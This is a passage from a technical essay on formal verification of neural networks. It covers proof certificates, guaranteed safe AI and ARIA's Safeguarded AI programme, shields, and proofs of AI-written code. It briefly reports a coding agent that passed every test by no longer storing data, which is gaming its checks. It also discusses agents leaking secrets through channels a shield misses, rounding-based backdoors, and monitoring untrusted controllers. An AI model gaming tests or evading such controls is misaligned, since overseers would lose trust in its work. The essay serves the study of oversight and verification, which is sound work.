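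Agate's penalties seem to come largely from missing evidence. Its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The detailed results fit this explanation. Agate got 46 penalties on ACAS Xu, where 47 properties are false, and 17 on a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, where 17 are false. But if the leading tools' proofs are right, the bug can't explain every penalty, because Agate got 18 on the image generators, where at most 13 properties can be false.

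ACT received three penalties on ACAS Xu. It found 46 of the 47 violations, so at least two of the penalties were for false alarms, where it answered "violated" for a property that holds.

SobolBox probably received its two penalties for false proofs. Both were for the image generators, where it found ten violations and the leading tools found twelve, and its sampling can easily miss a rare violation.

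A low count is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kaulen and colleagues explain in the 2025 rules that when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A false "verified" therefore goes unpenalized if no tool finds a counterexample.

### Counterexamples near the boundary

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so judges could have to accept one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. For example, the true maximum of y in the two-input network is 2, so the property "y is at most 2" holds. With a tolerance, however, the input x1 = 1 could count as a violation because y only just fails to exceed 2 there.

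The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that answered "verified".

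Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this is a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might change status on another machine. The fixed version makes the decision repeatable, which is enough for a competition, but it does not show a user how the deployed network will behave.

### Proof certificates

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. If the verifier instead produces a certificate with each verdict, users need to trust only the much smaller program that checks the certificate.

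**SAT.** The solver writes a log of the clauses it learns, usually in a format called DRAT. For most clauses, the checker assumes that the clause is false, fills in every value that the other clauses force, and looks for a contradiction. In the five-variable example, the solver learned "not a, or e". The checker sets a to true and e to false. The other clauses then force b, c and d to be true, but one clause forbids c and d together. This contradiction shows that the learned clause is valid, without using the guesses that led to it. If the log ends with a clause that nothing can satisfy, the formula is "unsat". Logs can be enormous. The one from Heule, Kullmann and Marek's 2016 solution of a problem about Pythagorean triples was about 200 terabytes.

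A synthesised controller needs no log, since a model checker can verify it directly. For a safety game, the winning region serves as a certificate. The checker confirms that every state in the region is safe and that, for every input, some output leads to a state in the region. This check takes one pass, however many passes the solver needed to find the region.

For linear arithmetic, Marabou records its case splits as a tree. As *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes, each final case in the tree has a Farkas vector, the list of weights that combines the constraints into a contradiction. A complete certificate for "y is at most 2.5" on the two-input network could look like this.

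| Case | Constraints to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off | half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1, and the upper line for the second ReLU | y ≤ 2 |
| First on, second off | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Both on | twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, then does the additions. Each result contradicts y > 2.5. The tree can also contain lemmas, such as "this ReLU's input is never positive, so its output is 0", and each lemma needs its own short proof.

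Marabou's built-in checker is still ordinary software. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that we must now trust the checker, and that one written in a functional programming language can use exact arithmetic and be proved sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes the first certified checker for network verification, which applies the Farkas lemma to Marabou's proof trees.

The 2022 paper that added certificates to Marabou reported only a small slowdown on ACAS Xu. The size of the certificates is a bigger concern. Reluplex's proof of Property 6 had about 550,000 final cases, so a certificate that stored one eight-byte weight per case for each of the network's 305 neurons would take up about 1.3 GB before compression.

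One way to shrink certificates is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a certificate with two parts. The first shows that the property holds for a simplified network, and the second shows that the simplified network allows everything the original can do. The implementation, which uses Marabou for proofs and CORA for the simplification, is still in progress.

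**MILP.** A checkable MILP log has to record each split, the weights behind each bound and the derivation of each cutting plane. The VIPR format records all of these, and an exact version of the open-source solver SCIP can write it. Commercial solvers generally do not write such logs, so most MILP verdicts have to be trusted without a check. For example, the soundness theorem in Deng and colleagues' paper assumes that the MILP solver is sound, and 206 of their 2,799 proofs called the commercial solver Gurobi at least once.

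The GPU-based bounding tools handle the largest problems, but their results are the hardest to certify. In principle, a β-CROWN bound is easy to check, because the certificate could list α and β and the checker could recompute the bound with careful rounding. The difficulty is the amount of data. At 0.37 MB per case, the figure for the small digit classifier, a million cases would take about 370 GB, and some controller proofs had billions of cases.

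The certificate can instead store only the splits and let the checker compute the bounds itself. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by the developers of NeuralSAT, takes this approach with a format that several verifiers can write. The files are much smaller, but the checker has to repeat much of the verifier's work. Even so, such a check could settle doubts like the one about ACT's 200 proofs for vision transformers.

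### Mistakes that a certificate cannot catch

A certificate shows that the verdict follows from the files the solver received. It usually concerns exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out a backdoor that depends on rounding. It also does not show that the property is the right one to verify.

Some mistakes in a property make the proof trivial. If a user swaps two limits and writes that x1 is at least 1 and at most −1, no input satisfies both. Every property then holds, and the solver correctly returns "unsat" at once. To catch this, the user can remove the output condition and rerun the query, which should then return "sat". The user can also test a property that should fail, such as "y is at most 1.9" for the two-input network. If the solver proves it, the query or the solver has an error.

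### A checklist for someone handed a verdict

1. Confirm that the network and property files are the ones in use, with no later training, compression or file conversion.
2. Read the property, and run the two tests above.
3. Find out whether the tool's method is sound.
4. Ask for the margin as well as the verdict. A margin of 0.5 leaves far more room for rounding than one of 0.00001.
5. Attack the deployed program itself, with the same hardware, precision and batch size that it will use in service.
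6. Run a second verifier that shares little code with the first. SuperSimple is a poor check on α,β-CROWN because both use auto_LiRPA.
7. If there is a certificate, run the checker independently, and find out whether it uses exact arithmetic.
8. If the weights came from someone you have no reason to trust, insist on a proof that includes the deployed network's rounding.
9. For a controller, ask what evidence supports the model of the environment.

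## What can be proved when the model is too large to verify

"Harmless" has no agreed formal statement, so a faster solver would not help prove that a general-purpose chatbot is harmless. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and a chatbot's true answer can misinform in the same way. Whether it does depends largely on how the user uses it, and whoever writes the property can't know whether an answer will end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger.

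Image benchmarks avoid a similar problem by using local robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the output. A solver can prove this useful property without a formal definition of "dog". Local robustness works badly for language because adding "not" to a request is a small change that should change the answer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) suggests stating the property in terms of an AI system's effects. It calls for a world model, which predicts what will happen if the AI gives a certain output; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model must cover every effect that is relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible, but it can leave out the rest.

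In this design, as Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a verifier checks the AI's outputs before they can affect anything. Suppose an AI proposes new settings for a chemical plant that must stay below 60 °C. If the verifier can establish from the world model that the temperature will stay below 50 °C, it lets the settings through. If it can establish only that the temperature will stay below 65 °C, it rejects them, even if the plant would actually have reached only 55 °C.

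The check works like a shield with a far more ambitious model of the environment. It doesn't require a proof about the AI's weights, so its dependence on the AI's size is small. A developer can also reuse the world model and the specification for the next AI, which Ammann considers an economic advantage.

The guarantee need not be absolute. A verifier might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, or only that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. The weakest proofs that Ammann describes show only that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran for long enough. Any real computation stops sooner and may miss a way for the system to fail.

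### Objections to the world model

Dickson objects that such a proof is about a model of the world, not the world itself. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to prove that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would have left the other 80%.

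Ammann replies that a model can be vague and still be right. "The temperature will stay below 50 °C" is true whether the plant reaches 20 °C or 49 °C. Where the model may be wrong, a monitor can compare its predictions with sensor readings and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two differ.

The reply is logically sound, and bound propagation rests on the same principle. But a network's weights are in a file, so a solver can prove that its relaxation includes everything the network does. For a model of a chemical plant, people can only argue for this from measurements. As with shields, a model broad enough to include everything the plant does may also rule out every useful action.

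One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second objection seems wrong to the extent that the guarantee is conditional, because it holds if the world model does, and monitoring can detect signs that the model has failed. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. That question is much harder to answer, and it concerns the systems people most want guarantees about.

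*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should learn a model that predicts its environment and, at the same time, build a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Earlier work has shown how to measure the difference between such a simplified version and the learned model. This approach could improve models and make them less laborious to build, but an error measured on past experience is still an estimate when conditions change.

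### Objections about scope

Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a world model would have to simulate the virus in a human body over years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

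A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A SAT solver or BDDs could handle this property, because it concerns strings of letters and a finite-state machine can compare a string with a list. But a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass the check.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of one human brain. Ammann answers that a cautious model needs only a range for each quantity, not its exact value. Reachability tools treat their initial sets the same way, but wide ranges can make their proofs fail, as in the cart-pole benchmark.

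Dickson and Ammann disagree less about how far ahead a guarantee can extend. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, and Ammann thinks short periods can be enough. In one design, a powerful but untrusted controller may act only if a simple, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety afterward. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead. The hard proof is about the trusted controller, which can be small.

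Dickson's last objection is that an outsider can't tell whether a proof describes the system they are using. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check which model is answering. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, accepts that this is unsolved and points to zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Researchers would still have to adapt them to systems of this size.

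### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The best-known attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

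The programme has since changed course twice. In late 2025 it abandoned a call for a team to develop specialised machine learning. ARIA (2025) reported that the programme would probably have selected nobody, because it now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon. The £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof. Then in May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a new thesis that puts cybersecurity first. In it, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

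ARIA also cancelled a second call for projects on physical systems. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects that share £22 million and test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The programme still has physical systems among its longer-term aims, but for now it mostly concerns code. This focus avoids much of the world-model problem, because code, unlike a virus, already has a precise description. It also means the programme will probably end without settling the argument between Ammann and Dickson.

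### Options that need no model of the whole world

Other approaches prove less and are closer to use.

| Approach | What the proof covers | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Certified training | A whole network on a small input set | Interval bounds in training, then branch and bound |
| Compositional proof | A whole network, one part at a time | Any network verifier |
| Interpretability-based proof | A whole network's average accuracy | A purpose-built program that computes bounds |
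| Shield | The actions an AI may take | BDDs or SAT |
| Verified filter | A small network that screens inputs or outputs | Branch and bound |
| Proof of generated code | A program that the AI wrote | A proof checker, often helped by SAT or SMT |

### Training a network to be provable

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds as part of the training signal. The six image classifiers in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark were trained with MTL-IBP, which penalises both mistakes on images altered by an attack and mistakes that interval arithmetic cannot rule out. The second penalty pushes the network towards weights for which even crude bounds are tight.

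The two-input network shows why this can reduce accuracy. Interval arithmetic bounds y by 4, which is too high to prove that y is at most 2.5. If training shrinks all four first-layer weights to 0.6 of their original size, the interval bound falls to 2.4, which is low enough. But the true maximum also falls, from 2 to 1.2, so the network can no longer produce outputs between 1.2 and 2, which its task may need.

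Ladner and colleagues report that the normal-width networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, are 83.5% accurate when trained for changes of 2/255 and 57.2% accurate when trained for 8/255. Ordinary classifiers have exceeded 95% on the same images for years, so accuracy is at least 11 percentage points lower for the smaller change and about 38 lower for the larger. Many of those classifiers are bigger, which may account for some of the difference.

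Losses of this size might be acceptable in a component with one narrow safety function. The developer of a general-purpose model seems very unlikely to accept them, particularly for a property as limited as local robustness.

### Splitting the proof into parts

Memory limits how large a network a verifier can handle, and verifying the network one part at a time takes less memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a framework that does this with any existing verifier. The proof for the later part assumes that its inputs satisfy some condition, and the proof for the earlier part guarantees that they do. CoVeNN searches for a suitable condition by repeated refinement.

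Splitting can also shorten the search. If each half of a network has 20 unstable neurons, the whole network has up to 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion. Checking the halves separately involves at most 2²¹ cases in total, about two million.

Whether cutting a network into parts helps depends on the condition we choose at the cut. Suppose we cut the two-input network just after its ReLUs. The condition "each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2" is easy to prove, but it allows y to reach 4. The condition "the two outputs add up to at most 2.5" is strong enough, but proving it is as hard as the original problem. A useful condition lies between these extremes, and some networks may not have one.

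When a language model is split into parts, many values pass from one part to the next. The smallest GPT-2 passes 768 values per token between layers, or 76,800 for a text of 100 tokens. Bounding each value with its own interval takes little memory but discards the relations between values, so errors grow with every part. Keeping those relations uses up the memory that splitting was meant to save.

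### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof of the network's performance. Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Every model had one attention layer with one head and fewer than 10,000 weights.

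The property was a lower bound on the model's average accuracy over all inputs. Brute force can establish this exactly by running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A shorter proof starts from the explanation that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and the rest of the model copies whatever the head attends to. The proof then bounds how much attention the smaller numbers can receive and how far they can shift the output toward a wrong answer.

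Gross and colleagues compared 102 such proof strategies. A proof whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size still guaranteed more than 90% accuracy. The best of the shorter proofs guaranteed only a little over 80%, although the models are almost always right. The real weights differ from the idealised algorithm in small, patternless ways that the explanation doesn't capture, and a proof has to cover the case where all these differences reduce accuracy as much as possible at once.

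This makes the method a strict test of explanations, since a wrong one gives a poor bound. It looks much less promising as a route to guarantees about large models. A frontier model has many layers in which those leftover errors can build up, and nobody has an explanation of one that is close to complete. An average accuracy is also a weaker guarantee than a property that holds for every input.

### Guarding an unverified model

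A shield can limit what an AI agent does, no matter how large its model is. Suppose an agent can read files and send emails, and the rule is that once it has read a confidential file, it may not send an email until a person approves. A shield needs one bit of memory to enforce this rule, and a BDD-based tool can synthesise the shield immediately.

The guarantee covers only emails. If the agent can also open web pages, it might leak the secret in a web address, so the rule must list every channel. Someone must also have labelled the confidential files correctly. These problems are familiar in computer security. More parameters don't by themselves make them worse, but a more capable agent may be better at finding a channel missing from the rule.

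Where a rule depends on meaning, the guard itself has to be a neural network. The safeNLP benchmark proposal suggests using its small verified classifiers to screen text before a larger model receives it. The classifiers have 128 hidden neurons, so the benchmark allows a verifier only 20 seconds per property.

The safeNLP properties show how easily such a guarantee can leave out something important. Each property requires the classifier to output "yes" throughout a box around variants of a relevant sentence, such as a medical question, but none requires it to output "no" for any input. A classifier that flags every sentence would therefore satisfy all 1,080 properties and be useless as a filter.

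### Proving the code that a model writes

AI has changed formal guarantees most in software. Max Tegmark goes furthest in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, proposing that people stop deploying their most powerful networks. The networks would instead write what they have learned as ordinary programs, with proofs, and people would deploy those programs.

Proving things about a program used to take enormous effort. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C code, took roughly 20 person-years. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

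AI systems do a growing share of this work, often in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, an implementation of a common compression format with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data, at any setting, returns the original. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca) reports that the company Harmonic used its agent Aristotle to fix bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers, then to prove that a faster version gives the same results.

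Fonseca also reports that the start-up SF-Tensor is writing a formal description of the low-level language that NVIDIA's GPUs run. With such a description, a proof about a neural network's GPU code could cover the rounding that most network verifiers ignore.

Lean mainly checks proofs, so the AI has to find them. For questions about individual bits, Lean can call the SAT solver CaDiCaL and check its log. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a flawed proof fails the check.

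A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The round-trip property of lean-zip doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it too. Lorica describes a real case of the same kind of failure, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data and still passed every test. A proof would have prevented this only if someone had specified that the database must keep the data it receives.

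The proof also covers nothing else the model does. An AI that writes flawless compression software might still give dangerous advice. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI-written verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks replacing capable models altogether would be uncompetitive. Many of the tasks people give language models, such as summarising a letter, have no specification to prove a program against, and no known program does them well.

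### Guarantees that hold with a certain probability

Statistical methods work on models of any size because they only need to run the model. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer a statistical method called conformal prediction. For the two-input network, we could draw 999 random inputs and record the largest output. The probability that the next input drawn in the same way produces a larger output is at most 1 in 1,000.

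A statistical bound on a model's failure rate can be proved, but the proof assumes that future inputs resemble past ones. The bound doesn't cover inputs that an attacker picks, and it no longer holds if users start to behave differently. Even when it holds, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day.

Randomised smoothing does cover attackers. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change within a distance of

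σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the amount of noise, p is the probability of the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.32, measured as the total size of the change.

Because p is estimated by sampling, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. It applies to the noisy procedure, not the original classifier, so the user has to deploy that procedure, which can mean running the classifier thousands of times per answer. More noise protects against larger changes to the input but makes the answers less accurate.

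### Solvers written by AI

AI can also write the programs that search for proofs. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It scored less than 3% below α,β-CROWN. They also work on nnenum, an older verifier that finished eleventh. Vibecheck settled 3,108 instances in the main track and nnenum settled 1,378, although nnenum ran without a GPU and entered only about half as many benchmarks.

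Two months of work produced vibecheck, a tool close to one that several universities had developed over years. But Bak and Wehbe are experts who knew what to ask for, and most of vibecheck's techniques were already in the literature. They describe its GPU search procedure as "maybe new".

SAT solvers have improved in a similar way. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues at NVIDIA let language-model agents repeatedly rewrite solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and keep the changes that helped. The resulting solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. SAT is well suited to this because a program can check every answer and measure every speed-up.

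Each extra neuron can double the number of cases a solver must check, so a faster solver does not necessarily scale better. Larger advances come from ideas that remove cases, such as clipping. AI may well find more such ideas. It has already improved the scaling for 3-SAT, though not in a way that speeds up solvers used in practice.

Ammann hopes that AI will also find certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, that a small trusted program can check with far less computation than it took to find them. Certificates for neural controllers aren't always that easy to check, and the quadrotor certificates took hours.

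Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving but would give little help with modelling and specification before superintelligence. The prediction about proving has held up well, but the one about modelling and specification is harder to judge. Language models can now draft specifications, but they make mistakes that a proof can't reveal, as in the experiment with plain-English descriptions of circuits. Ammann argues that as proofs become plentiful, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people read and challenge them.
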